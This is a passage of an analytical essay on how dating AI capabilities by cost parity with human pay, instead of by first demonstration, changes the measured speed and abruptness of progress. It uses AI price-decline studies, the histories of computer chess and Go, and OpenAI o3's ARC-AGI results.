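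The intervals around these numbers are wide. The 90% interval for the total is 2.4 to 11.5 on GPQA Diamond and 5.3 to 25.9 on AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the central estimate is 4.7, but the interval is 0.7 to 32, and Gundlach and colleagues say the data are consistent with no progress. This uncertainty is unfortunate because software engineering is where the cost of AI is easiest to compare with a wage.

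MIT's rates are lower than Epoch's, but the two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Epoch's data include the fast early period before April 2024 and some very large price drops in 2026. On contest mathematics, a thirteenfold fall is well inside MIT's interval.

The MIT study also found that prices fell faster at high scores than at low ones. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. This may be the same pattern that Epoch found over time, since AI reached the highest scores most recently. A first demonstration sets a new level of performance, so the higher rate is probably the better guide to how fast its cost will fall in the first year or so.

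MIT also found that the cost of running the best model available rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even while prices fall. If prices fall tenfold but the next improvement in the score needs a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The rising cost of records can raise *m*, and so lengthen the lag for each new capability, but it does not affect *f*.

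### The Oxford price index

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured a much slower fall. Zhu used 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores to build a price index for AI, like those statistical agencies use for computers, covering January 2025 to July 2026.

There are two common ways to build such an index. A *matched-model* index tracks the price of each product already on sale. Suppose a company sells one model for $10 per million tokens and then releases a much better one, also for $10. No price has changed, so the matched-model index doesn't move. A *hedonic* index uses an estimate of how price varies with quality to calculate what a product of constant quality would have cost each month. In this example it falls, because buyers now get for $10 what would previously have cost more.

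Zhu's matched-model index fell about 7% a year. The hedonic index, which holds quality constant, fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or by a factor of about 1.7. That factor ranged from 1.4 to 2.4 depending on how Zhu treated errors in the quality scale. The average posted price of models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

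If costs fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, a hundredfold extra cost would take about nine years to disappear, five times as long as at Epoch's rate. But Zhu's index measures something different.

The index covers price per token. If a new model has the same price per token as its predecessor but gets the same score with a tenth as many tokens, it costs a tenth as much to use, and the index shows no drop.

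It also describes how price relates to quality across all models on sale, including expensive ones that a cost-conscious buyer would ignore. Cost parity depends only on the cheapest system that does the task well enough. When Zhu followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token still fell only 1.6-fold a year for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3-fold for those in the top quarter. So tracking only the cheapest model explains little of the gap by itself.

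Finally, the rate of price decline depends on the period and the performance level. In Epoch's data, prices fall fastest just after a new level appears. Many models were already above the January 2025 median at the start of the period, so that early part of the decline had mostly happened.

A per-task version of the Oxford index would be the natural test of Epoch's estimate, but the data don't allow one yet. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. The resulting estimates are all too uncertain to show whether per-task prices rose or fell, and Zhu withdrew the per-task result in an earlier version of the paper. The per-task prices also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest costs, so Zhu says they can't be used to test Epoch's estimated decline.

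Some evidence suggests that the cost per task fell sharply during the months when the Oxford index was flat. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post by the neuroscience software consultancy CatalystNeuro, uses figures from Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models. The level of capability that cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 cost $0.022 in August. The consultancy wanted a model to read about ten thousand papers and find the ones that reused shared datasets. This cost a little over $100 at August's prices and would have cost several thousand dollars at March's. The figures cover one level of capability, chosen to illustrate a point, so they can't support a general forecast. They do show that the cheapest way to do a task can become far cheaper while posted prices per token hardly move.

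### Which rate to use

The next table turns each estimate into a lag.

| Measure | Fall per year | Lag from a ratio of 10 | Lag from a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman: cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13× | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues: cost of a benchmark run at a constant score | 5–10× | 1.0–1.4 years | 2.0–2.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues: better algorithms only | 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
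| Zhu: price per token at constant quality | 1.7× | 4.5 years | 9.0 years |

The top two rows are the right kind of measure for dating parity because both track the cheapest way to reach a fixed standard, including the number of tokens it takes. By these measures, a capability that first costs 100 times the parity level would reach parity in about two to three years. The third row is a cautious choice for a forecaster who doubts that competition will keep cutting markups. The last row suits someone buying a fixed number of tokens from typical models, which is not how anyone would look for parity.

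Even the right kind of measure may exaggerate the rate if cheap models were trained on a benchmark's questions and so score higher than their ability warrants. Zhu tested for this in the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Nine of them could show the problem, and six had patterns consistent with it, although other differences between generations of models could produce the same patterns. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of the models but slowed the measured price decline. Under one method the annual factor of decline dropped from 2.4 to 1.5, and under Zhu's main method the change was small enough to be due to chance.

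A parity date taken from such a benchmark could be too early for the same reason. The only remedy is to rerun the actual task with the cheaper model.

Subsidies can also distort the rate. One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary asked how much of the fall came from AI companies selling at a loss. A constant subsidy doesn't affect *f*, because it lowers the price by the same proportion at both dates, but a growing one does. If a provider charged its full running cost at the start of a year and half its running cost at the end, and the price fell thirteenfold, the running cost would have fallen only six and a half times.

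### Costs that don't fall with the price of AI

Another reader of the Epoch summary objected that using AI for real work also requires retries, checking and a person to sign off the result, and expected the cost of all this to fall much more slowly than thirteenfold a year. This can be built into the formula. Let *c* be the part of the starting cost ratio that comes from checking, and suppose that it stays the same while the rest falls by a factor of *f* each year. Then

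parity lag = ln((*m* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)) ÷ ln(*f*) years

In the invented example of the German contract, the March system cost $5,000 per success, 12.5 times the translator's $400 fee. Each success took 2.5 attempts on average, and checking them accounted for $250 of the $5,000, or 62.5% of the translator's fee. If all the costs fell thirteenfold a year, parity would take about twelve months. If only the price of running the model fell at that rate, it would have to drop from $4,750 to $150 per success, which would take sixteen months. In that second case, parity would take twenty-one months with a success rate of 30% instead of 40%, and the system would never reach it with a rate of 25%.

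Checking the AI's work has little effect on the lag between first demonstration and cost parity until it costs nearly as much as the person. If the AI starts at 100 times the human fee and its cost falls thirteenfold a year, the lag is 1.8 years without checking. It rises to 2.1 years if checking costs half the human fee, and to 2.7 years if checking costs 90% of it. Success rates usually improve as well, so there are fewer failed attempts to check.

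Physical work takes even longer to reach cost parity, as driverless taxis illustrate. A taxi company that replaces its drivers with AI has to pay for the cars, their sensors, charging, cleaning and staff who help vehicles that get stuck, and cheaper tokens don't reduce most of these costs. Roodman and Bye compare AI with the lithium battery, a physical technology that improved unusually fast, and find that the price of thought has fallen 18 times faster on a logarithmic scale. The same excess cost would therefore take 18 times as long to disappear at the battery's rate. Battery costs fell about a hundredfold between 1991 and 2024, according to TechSpot, so a hundredfold excess would last 33 years at that rate. If the cost of a driverless ride fell as fast, a service that started at twice the cost of a taxi with a driver would reach parity in about five years. A digital task with the same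 excess would take about three months at Epoch's rate.

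## How the choice of date changes the measured speed of progress

A parity lag delays a capability's arrival, but it changes the measured speed of progress only if the lag differs between skill levels. The formulas below for the size of this effect follow from the definitions, not from published findings, and the figures in the first examples are invented.

The date of cost parity is the date of first demonstration plus the parity lag. The crossing time is the date for the top of the human skill range minus the date for the bottom, so

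crossing time by cost parity = crossing time by first demonstration + lag at the top − lag at the bottom

Suppose AI's first demonstrations of beginner-level and expert-level performance are three years apart, and its costs fall thirteenfold a year, Epoch AI's latest estimate. At each level, the lag in years from first demonstration to cost parity is ln(*m*) ÷ ln(*f*), where *m* is the ratio of AI's cost to a human's at first demonstration and *f* is the factor by which AI's cost falls each year.

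| Case | Cost ratio, beginner | Cost ratio, expert | Lag, beginner | Lag, expert | Crossing time by parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ratio at both levels | 100 | 100 | 1.8 years | 1.8 years | 3.0 years |
| Expert work relatively dearer for AI | 10 | 1,000 | 0.9 years | 2.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Expert work relatively cheaper for AI | 100 | 1 | 1.8 years | 0 | 1.2 years |

For the same systems, a forecaster who uses cost parity would therefore measure progress at either 0.4 or 2.5 times the speed found by one who uses first demonstration.

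Dating capabilities by cost parity instead of first demonstration could make progress look slower if the cost of AI rises faster with skill than the cost of people, and faster if the reverse is true. Progress could look slower if a beginner charges $50 for a task and an expert $100, while the first AI successes cost $500 at the beginner's level and $100,000 at the expert's. It could look faster if the first success costs $5,000 at either level, while the beginner charges $50 and the expert $5,000. The human cost here is per task, so an expert who charges three times as much an hour as a beginner but finishes in a third of the time costs the same.

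When both cost ratios are above 1 and costs fall at the same rate at both levels, the formula simplifies:

change in crossing time = ln(*m* at the top ÷ *m* at the bottom) ÷ ln(*f*)

An error that affects both cost ratios equally therefore cancels out, so the measured speed can be right even when both parity dates are wrong. An analyst who uses Indian instead of American pay will date parity later at both levels, but the crossing time won't change if Indian pay is lower by the same factor for beginners and experts. The error no longer cancels when a ratio is below 1, because a lag cannot be negative. With ratios of 0.5 and 50, only the expert lag counts, and the three-year crossing becomes 4.5 years.

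An error in the rate of price decline does not cancel. If costs fell only threefold a year, the slow case would take 7.2 years and the fast case −1.2 years. A negative crossing time means that AI becomes cheaper than experts before it becomes cheaper than beginners, which can happen where pay rises steeply with skill. For example, a $300 AI translation that is good enough for lawyers is cheaper than a professional's at $400, but more expensive than a student's rough version at $50.

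Costs may also fall at different rates at different levels. The MIT study of AI prices found that they fell faster at high benchmark scores than at low ones. Suppose AI initially costs 100 times as much as a human at both levels, and its costs fall fivefold a year for beginner-level work and thirteenfold for expert-level work. The lags between first demonstration and cost parity are then 2.9 and 1.8 years, and the crossing time is 1.9 years when measured by cost parity, compared with three years by first demonstration.

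The same arithmetic applies to trends such as METR's time horizon. Suppose the horizon doubles every three months when dated by first demonstration, the ratio of AI cost to human cost is already above 1, and each doubling of the horizon raises that ratio by a quarter. If AI costs fall thirteenfold a year, each doubling adds about one month to the lag between first demonstration and cost parity, so the horizon doubles about every four months when dated by cost parity. On METR's software tasks, the ratio seems to stay at a few per cent as the horizon grows, which makes the lag zero and the two doubling times equal.

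A 1.8-year difference in lag adds 60% to a three-year crossing but less than 4% to the 49 years that AI Impacts estimates for chess. The choice of date can still matter for chess, because computing got cheaper more slowly in the last century than AI does now, and the lags in chess were much longer.

### Chess, from a supercomputer to a phone

Chess and Go have some of the best-documented crossing times, but games have no natural wage, because hardly anyone hires a chess player to win games the way firms hire translators to translate. Anyone who wants a cost-parity date therefore has to construct the human price, which is harder than establishing the history of the machines.

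The whole effort to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, not just the hardware, cost IBM about $5 million, according to Alterio (2007) in *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later*. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, describes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* a machine with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. A leading PC program of the time examined 15,000 to 20,000 a second, at most one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed, according to Tom Halfhill's 1997 article in the magazine Byte, which Middleton (1998) reposted in *Kasparov v. Deep Blue revisited*.

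| Year | Program | Machine | Positions per second | Result | Known price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 30 processors and 480 chess chips | 200 million | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ | About $5 million for the whole feat |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Commercially available computer | | Drew 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik | |
| 2005 | Shredder 9 | 1.2 GHz desktop processor | | Rating passed the best human's | |
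| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Server with two processors | 8–9 million | Beat Kramnik 4–2 | $137.50 for the home version |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4 | 528 MHz phone | Under 20,000 | Won a tournament that included grandmasters | €49.99 for the previous version |

Hsu thought in 1999 that a newer chess chip, searching about 30 million positions a second, might let a desktop computer or even a laptop beat the world champion. Ordinary processors with better software did it instead. The phone program of 2009 examined no more positions a second than the PC program of 1997. It also examined fewer than ChipTest, an ancestor of Deep Blue, which searched 50,000 a second in 1985. Halfhill noted that ChipTest could not come close to beating a world champion.

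The dates for ordinary machines are less certain than the date of Deep Blue's win. Kramnik was world champion when he lost to Deep Fritz in 2006, as FIDE reported in *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). But Deep Fritz ran on a server, at 9.46 million positions a second according to ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*. A customer who ran the home version on a cheap PC got a weaker player. The 2005 date comes from a blog post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which uses the yearly winners of the Swedish rating list.

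The speed of the games also matters. Hsu reports that Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 4½–1½ to a PC program in fast games in 1998 but beat it 1½–½ at normal speed. An ordinary PC could therefore beat one of the world's best players at fast chess a year after Deep Blue's win.

The evidence shows that the phone could play like a grandmaster, but not that it could beat a champion. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) reports a score of 9½ out of 10 and a performance rating of 2938, which is higher than Kasparov ever reached. *Mercosur Cup 2009*, a page by HIARCS, the maker of the program's chess engine, lists opponents rated from 2342 to 2522, with an average of 2427. A score of 95% adds 400 × log₁₀(9.5 ÷ 0.5), or 511 points, to that average. If the phone had drawn one of the games it won, its performance rating would have been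 2809, so a rating based on many more games is a better guide. HIARCS gives 2749 for an earlier version of the engine on a handheld device in September 2009, well above the 2500 a player needs for the grandmaster title.

### Chess in the laboratory and at home

When there is no human wage to compare with a machine's cost, a rough substitute for cost parity is the date when a machine that a household could buy reached a given level. The table compares these dates with the dates of first demonstration for two levels, that of an average tournament player, rated about 1500, and that of the world champion.

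| | Average player | World champion | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration on any machine | 1968 | 1997 | 29 years |
| First household machine | 1984 at the latest | 2005 | At least 21 years |
| Lag | At most 16 years | 8 years | |

The 1968 date is for Mac Hack VI, which ran on a laboratory computer at MIT and reached a rating of 1529 at the end of that year. The Swedish list starts in 1984 with a home chess computer rated 1631. The two ratings come from different lists, so they are only roughly comparable.

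The lag halved between the two levels, from 16 years to 8, so progress looked faster to people with home computers than to people with access to the best machines. The formula gives a household crossing of 29 + 8 − 16 = 21 years. The household crossing would be longer if some home machine had reached 1500 before 1984, but for it to last 29 years, a home machine would have had to play at that level in 1976, when home computers had barely appeared. Counting Deep Fritz's drawn match in 2002 as champion-level play would shorten the household crossing to about 18 years.

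AI Impacts' figure of 49 years dates the bottom of the range by first demonstration and the top by something closer to cost parity. It starts with a program from 1957, when only large institutions had computers. It ends in 2006, when a program on the Swedish list, which covers programs that people could buy and never included Deep Blue, passed the best human rating. AI Impacts had good reason to prefer ratings to a single match, but using first demonstration at both ends gives 40 years, from the 1957 program to Deep Blue's win.

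More money might have brought even the 1997 date forward, though more chips alone might not have been enough. Hsu notes that someone willing to spend enough could have built a machine more than a hundred times faster than Deep Blue without better chips. But he blames the 1996 defeat mainly on gaps in the program's knowledge of chess, which Kasparov exploited.

### What a game of chess is worth

The obvious human price for champion-level chess is what champions are paid to play. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports a prize fund of $1.1 million for the 1997 match, with $700,000 for the winner. Kasparov lost, so he got $400,000, or about $67,000 for each of the six games. In 2006 Kramnik stood to get $1 million for a win (FIDE, *The duel continues*, 2006).

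If the whole $5 million counts as the cost of one match, Deep Blue cost 12.5 times Kasparov's $400,000 fee. But most of that money may have gone to development, which the definition of cost parity excludes. Hsu's team spent three years designing the first version of the chip. If running the finished machine for the nine days of the match cost less than $400,000, which seems likely, Deep Blue had already reached cost parity when it won. Even with development included, thirteen matches at Kasparov's fee would have covered the $5 million, but IBM dismantled the machine instead of playing more matches.

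The player's fee may not be the right comparison for IBM, because the company was paying for a first demonstration, which it could not have bought from a human player. Schaeffer and Plaat report IBM's claim that the 1996 match alone brought it more than $250 million worth of free advertising.

For someone who wants a strong opponent at home, the human price is much lower. Suppose an enthusiast in 2006 spent $5,000 on a computer as fast as the one that beat Kramnik, plus $137.50 on the program, and played 100 games. Each game would cost about $51. (The computer's price and the number of games are assumptions.) The total of about $5,100 is a thousandth of IBM's $5 million nine and a half years earlier, a fall of about twofold a year. If only a tenth of the $5 million was for the machine itself, the fall was about 1.6-fold a year.

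With a twofold improvement each year, the date of cost parity for champion-level chess depends on the human price. The $100 and $5 prices are assumptions.

| Human price per game | What it represents | Date of cost parity |
|---|---|---|
| $67,000 | Kasparov's fee for losing in 1997 | 1997, or about 2001 if one match has to cover IBM's whole cost |
| $100 | A practice game with a strong coach | End of 2005 |
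| $5 | A game with a casual opponent | About 2010 |
| Nothing | A game with a friend | Never |

The constructed price has a large effect on the crossing time. If the 1984 home machine cost no more than $500 and its owner played 100 games on it, average-level play cost at most $5 a game. If every level of player is worth $5 a game, the crossing from average player to champion takes 26 years, from 1984 to 2010. If the average player is worth $5 a game and the champion $67,000, it can take 13 years, from 1984 to 1997. By first demonstration, it took 29 years. Both cost-parity figures are minimums, because 1984 is the latest possible start date.

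The 13-year result is an extreme example of expert pay making progress look fast. The champion's fee is thousands of times higher than an ordinary player's because organisers pay for a famous name as well as good moves. In most occupations, the best workers' pay is much closer to the average, so this effect should be weaker there.

### Go, from a cluster to a single machine

Go programs went from expensive to cheap much faster. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. It ran on many computers with a total of 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, according to an encyclopedia article reproduced by O'Reilly. A version that ran on a single computer won 499 of 500 games against other Go programs, and the larger version beat it 77% of the time.

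Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* reports that the large version of AlphaGo had about 25 times as many processors as the small one. The large version's 77% win rate against the small one corresponds to a lead of about 210 points on the usual rating model, or about 45 points for each doubling of hardware.

DeepMind may not have needed a cluster to beat Fan Hui. The version of AlphaGo that ran on the cluster won 77% of its games against the version that ran on a single computer. If it had the same chance of winning each game against Fan Hui, then he and the single-computer version were equally strong. If its chance was higher, as its 5–0 win suggests, the single-computer version was stronger than he was. The first demonstration that AI could beat a professional of Fan Hui's strength therefore probably has the same date for a cluster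 and a single computer.

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a harder opponent, Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Business Insider gives the same processor counts for this match, but they come from a paper published two months earlier, so the machine in the match may have been different. By October 2017 DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero, which ran on a single machine with four of Google's special-purpose AI chips. AlphaGo Zero's results support the 2017 date for superhuman Go. Go moved from a cluster to one machine in at most nineteen months, compared with eight years for chess to move from Deep Blue to a desktop.

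Like chess, Go has no natural wage, so the table uses three invented prices for a game against a top professional. It assumes that AlphaGo's processors cost $1 an hour each, that the special-purpose chips cost $10 an hour each, and that a game lasts three and a half hours, as the first one against Lee did. Under these assumptions, a game cost about $4,800 to run in March 2016 and $140 in October 2017.

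| Human price per game | Cost ratio, March 2016 | Cost ratio, October 2017 | Date of cost parity | Crossing time from 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.1 | 0.003 | March 2016 | 29 years |
| $1,000 | 4.8 | 0.14 | October 2017 at the latest | 30 years |
| $20 | 240 | 7 | 2018 to 2020 | 31–33 years |

The dates in the last row assume that costs kept falling by a factor of 2 to 13 a year after October 2017. The crossing times are minimums because they start from 1987, and Grace concludes that programs had passed human beginners by then. They also assume that beginner-level programs were already cheap in 1987.

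The human price varies 2,500-fold between the top and bottom rows, but the crossing time changes by only about four years out of thirty. The choice between first demonstration and cost parity matters much less for Go than for chess because the expensive period for Go was short.

Cost parity excludes the cost of training. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that repeating the experiments in DeepMind's paper would take about $35 million of computing. *Zero performance* (Pascutto, 2017) mentions a figure of $25 million from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and adds that nobody had explained where it came from. If a single buyer had to recover $35 million, the system would need to play about 700 games at $50,000 each, or 41,000 at $1,000 each. At $20 a game it could never recover the money, because each game cost more than that to run in 2017.

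Free Go programs were some way behind AlphaGo. An April 2017 post in the forum thread *AlphaGo and custom hardware?* lists the strength of Go programs and the number of processors each used. Leela, a free program, was at about 8 dan on two processors, roughly the level of the best amateurs. AlphaGo was beyond the top professional rank on about 2,000. The poster warned that the numbers were not exact, but they suggest that going from the best amateurs to beyond the best professionals took about a thousand times as much hardware.

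Whether this thousandfold increase slows the measured progress again depends on the human price. If a champion charges a thousand times as much as a strong amateur, the ratio of AI cost to human price is the same at both levels, and cost parity gives the same crossing time as first demonstration. If both charge the same fee and AI costs more than that fee at each level, the lag between first demonstration and cost parity is longer for the champion, by 2.7 years if AI costs fall thirteenfold a year.

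## How the choice of date changes the measured abruptness of progress

Measured abruptness, unlike measured speed, depends on how much of the progress between two dates came in a single step. If capabilities are dated by first demonstration, one very expensive run can make years' worth of progress appear in a day, even though performance per dollar is rising no faster than before. If they are dated by cost parity, progress can look abrupt when steadily falling prices make hundreds of tasks cheaper to automate than to pay people to do within the same few months.

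### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts sizes a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure had been rising by *r* a year, the old trend predicts a value *T* for today, and the new result is *V*, then

size of the discontinuity = (*V* − *T*) ÷ *r* years

For a measure that grows by a constant percentage, the same formula applies to its logarithm.

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers started with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They then examined 37 trends and found ten events that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, plus five that equaled between ten and a hundred years. Because they looked where people already suspected a jump, we can't use these counts to estimate how often technologies jump in general.

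As with nuclear weapons, the size of a jump depends on the measure. For the cotton gin, AI Impacts suggests two measures, cotton ginned per person per day and value of cotton ginned per cost. A very expensive gin could greatly increase the first while barely changing the second. First demonstration and cost parity differ in the same way, because only cost parity takes expense into account.

In its description of the project, quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts calls recent Go programs a particularly important case and asks for their ratings "adjusted for hardware". The large version of AlphaGo used 25 times as many processors as the single-computer version, and DeepMind rated it about 250 points higher. If Go programs had been gaining 50 points a year (an assumed figure), the extra processors alone would look like five years of progress.

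The effect of a budget can be worked out more generally. Suppose that performance depends on how much useful computing a system gets, and that a dollar buys *g* times as much of it each year. If developers had always spent the same amount per task and one of them suddenly spends *J* times as much, the record jumps ahead by

ln(*J*) ÷ ln(*g*) years

This has the same form as the lag formula, because the developer paid to get a result early that everyone else could get by waiting. If later developers go back to ordinary budgets, the record will not improve for the same number of years.

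If only the chips improve, at 49% a year, spending a hundred times the usual budget gains about eleven and a half years, which AI Impacts would call a moderate discontinuity. If the cost of a given result falls thirteenfold a year, the same spending gains only 1.8 years, and a ten-year jump would take about 140 billion times the usual budget. When costs fall this fast, extra spending is therefore unlikely to produce a jump large enough for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity, though a sudden two-year gain could still wreck a government's plans.

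The size of a jump also depends on which earlier trend we extend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* notes that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising. The industrial revolution looks like part of the trend if we extend that curve, but like an explosion if we extend the slow growth of the preceding millennia.

### OpenAI's o3 and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

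ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the format in 2019, and the puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, now runs the test.

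In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 at two levels of spending. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles with 6 attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts at each and about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI's earlier GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% (GPT-3, in 2020) to 5% (GPT-4o, in 2024).

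That earlier rate is 1.25 points a year. By AI Impacts' method, the cheaper run was a jump of about 56 years and the more expensive one a jump of about 65. Both count as moderate discontinuities, but there are two reasons not to take the figures literally. GPT-3's 0% is a floor, so a model close to solving its first puzzle scores the same as one that is nowhere near. The GPT series also leaves out OpenAI's o1, which came between GPT-4o and o3 and scored much higher than GPT-4o.

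Programs other than language models had already done far better than 5%. ARC Prize notes that simple brute-force search had reached up to 50% years before, and that a large combination of entries to its own competition could score 81% on another private set of puzzles. If the two sets are equally hard, o3's 75.7% was not a first demonstration, and its 87.5% beat the record by 6.5 points. The big jump was in what general-purpose language models could do, which ARC Prize considered the important development because a specialised puzzle program can't do much else. The date of the capability therefore depends on whether it means solving the puzzles with any program or with a general-purpose language model.

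The bigger budget explains only a small part of the jump. Going from 6 attempts to 1,024 added 11.8 points, or about nine years' progress on the GPT trend. On the price trend of thirteenfold a year, using 172 times the computing is equivalent to two years' progress. The other 70 points came from a new kind of model that works through many possible lines of reasoning, although the 6-attempt run was itself expensive compared with GPT-4o. ARC Prize thought that no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4 to such scores.

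### What the puzzles cost

The preview was not for sale, so ARC Prize estimated its cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of another OpenAI model. ARC Prize has since changed which model's price it uses twice.

Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted on the day of the announcement that 400 public puzzles had cost $6,677 at the lower setting, about $17 each, or $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize didn't publish a cost for the higher setting at first. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high, and in December 2025 to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

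The table applies each price to the total tokens used on the 100 semi-private puzzles, 33.5 million at the lower setting and 5.7 billion at the higher. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. The cost ratio is the cost per correct answer divided by that $5, and it excludes the cost of checking.

| Price used | Per million tokens | Lower setting, per puzzle | Cost ratio | Higher setting, per puzzle | Cost ratio |
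|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | 5.3 | $3,400 | 780 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | 53 | $34,000 | 7,800 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | 7.1 | $4,560 | 1,040 |

All six ratios are above 1, so the first demonstration came before cost parity whichever price we use. But if costs fall thirteenfold a year, the March price makes the estimated lag to parity almost a year longer than the first price does. At the March price, the 100 puzzles in the 75.7% run would have cost about $20,000, which is over ARC Prize's $10,000 spending limit.

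Not all rows in ARC Prize's table use the same token price, so their costs can't be compared directly. The table gives $167 a puzzle for the 400 public puzzles at the lower setting but $26 for the 100 semi-private ones, because the public row still uses the March price. At $80 per million tokens, the public puzzles cost about $22 each.

### When the puzzles reached cost parity

The competition programs that together scored 81% used little computing power, so specialised software may already have been cheaper than a person in December 2024. The dates here are for general-purpose models.

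| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, lower setting | 75.7% | $27 | 7.1 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, higher setting | 87.5% | $4,560 | 1,040 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 | 0.13 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | about $12 | 2.6 |
| July 2026 at the latest | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.0% | $0.67 | 0.15 |

The Gemini figures come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment on ARC Prize's results. By these figures, cost parity for a score of 75% came by 18 November 2025, at most eleven months after the first demonstration. The comment compares Gemini's $0.49 with $200 for the o3 preview, a 400-fold fall. At the December 2025 price, the fall was about 54-fold, or about eighty-fold a year. That is close to the 75-fold annual rate that Roodman found for scores AI has only just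 reached.

Cost parity came later for a score of 87.5%. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 Pro's result cost about a 390th as much as the o3 preview's, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The o3 preview cost $4,560 a puzzle, so GPT-5.2 Pro cost about $12, more than twice what ARC Prize paid people. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored 88.0% at $0.67 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. These results put parity between December 2025 and July 2026, twelve to nineteen months after the demonstration.

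If costs had fallen steadily by a factor of 13 a year, a cost ratio of 1,040 would have taken 2.7 years to disappear. The actual lag was much shorter, probably because the expensive run was an inefficient way to gain points. OpenAI used 172 times as much computing to gain 11.8 points, and a slightly better model could get the same points without the extra attempts. When a first demonstration depends on this kind of spending, parity will probably come sooner than the cost ratio on that day implies.

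The $5 human price is also rough. ARC Prize paid people who took part in its tests for the next version, ARC-AGI-2, $5 a puzzle plus $115 to $150 for showing up, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reports a human cost of $17 a puzzle for that version. If $17 is the right price for ARC-AGI-1 too, GPT-5.2 Pro had already reached parity in December 2025. The o3 preview still cost more than a person at every price in the first table.

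### How abrupt the same progress looks by each date

First demonstrations by general-purpose models raised the top ARC-AGI score from 5% to 87.5% within 2024, when OpenAI previewed o3. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored lower, with 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview and did not offer the same level of computing. It had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, which it said it had not done with the released model.

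Among models cheaper than a person, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 was 5% in 2024, 53% in April 2025, 75% in November 2025 and 88% by July 2026. The April model cost $2.52 a puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles are harder, so it was probably cheaper on ARC-AGI-1. The climb took about two years by this count, compared with months by first demonstration.

On the GPT trend of 1.25 percentage points a year, the rise from 5% to 53% is a jump of about 37 years of progress, compared with 65 years for the most expensive demonstration. Dating by cost parity removes a bit less than half of the measured discontinuity, and AI Impacts would still call the remaining discontinuity moderate.

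ARC Prize's leaderboard calculates costs from retail prices and limits each run to $10,000. For 100 puzzles, that is $100 each, or 20 times the human price. A date taken from a leaderboard with a limit like this can fall between the first demonstration and cost parity.

### Jumps that a budget doesn't explain

In other cases the jump remains when we allow for cost. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, a few weeks after Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%, though The Decoder reports that a system from Poetiq was ahead of both. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per puzzle, or about $3.60 per correct answer. People were paid $5 per correct answer, not counting their show-up fee, so the jump appears whether we use the date of first demonstration or of cost parity.

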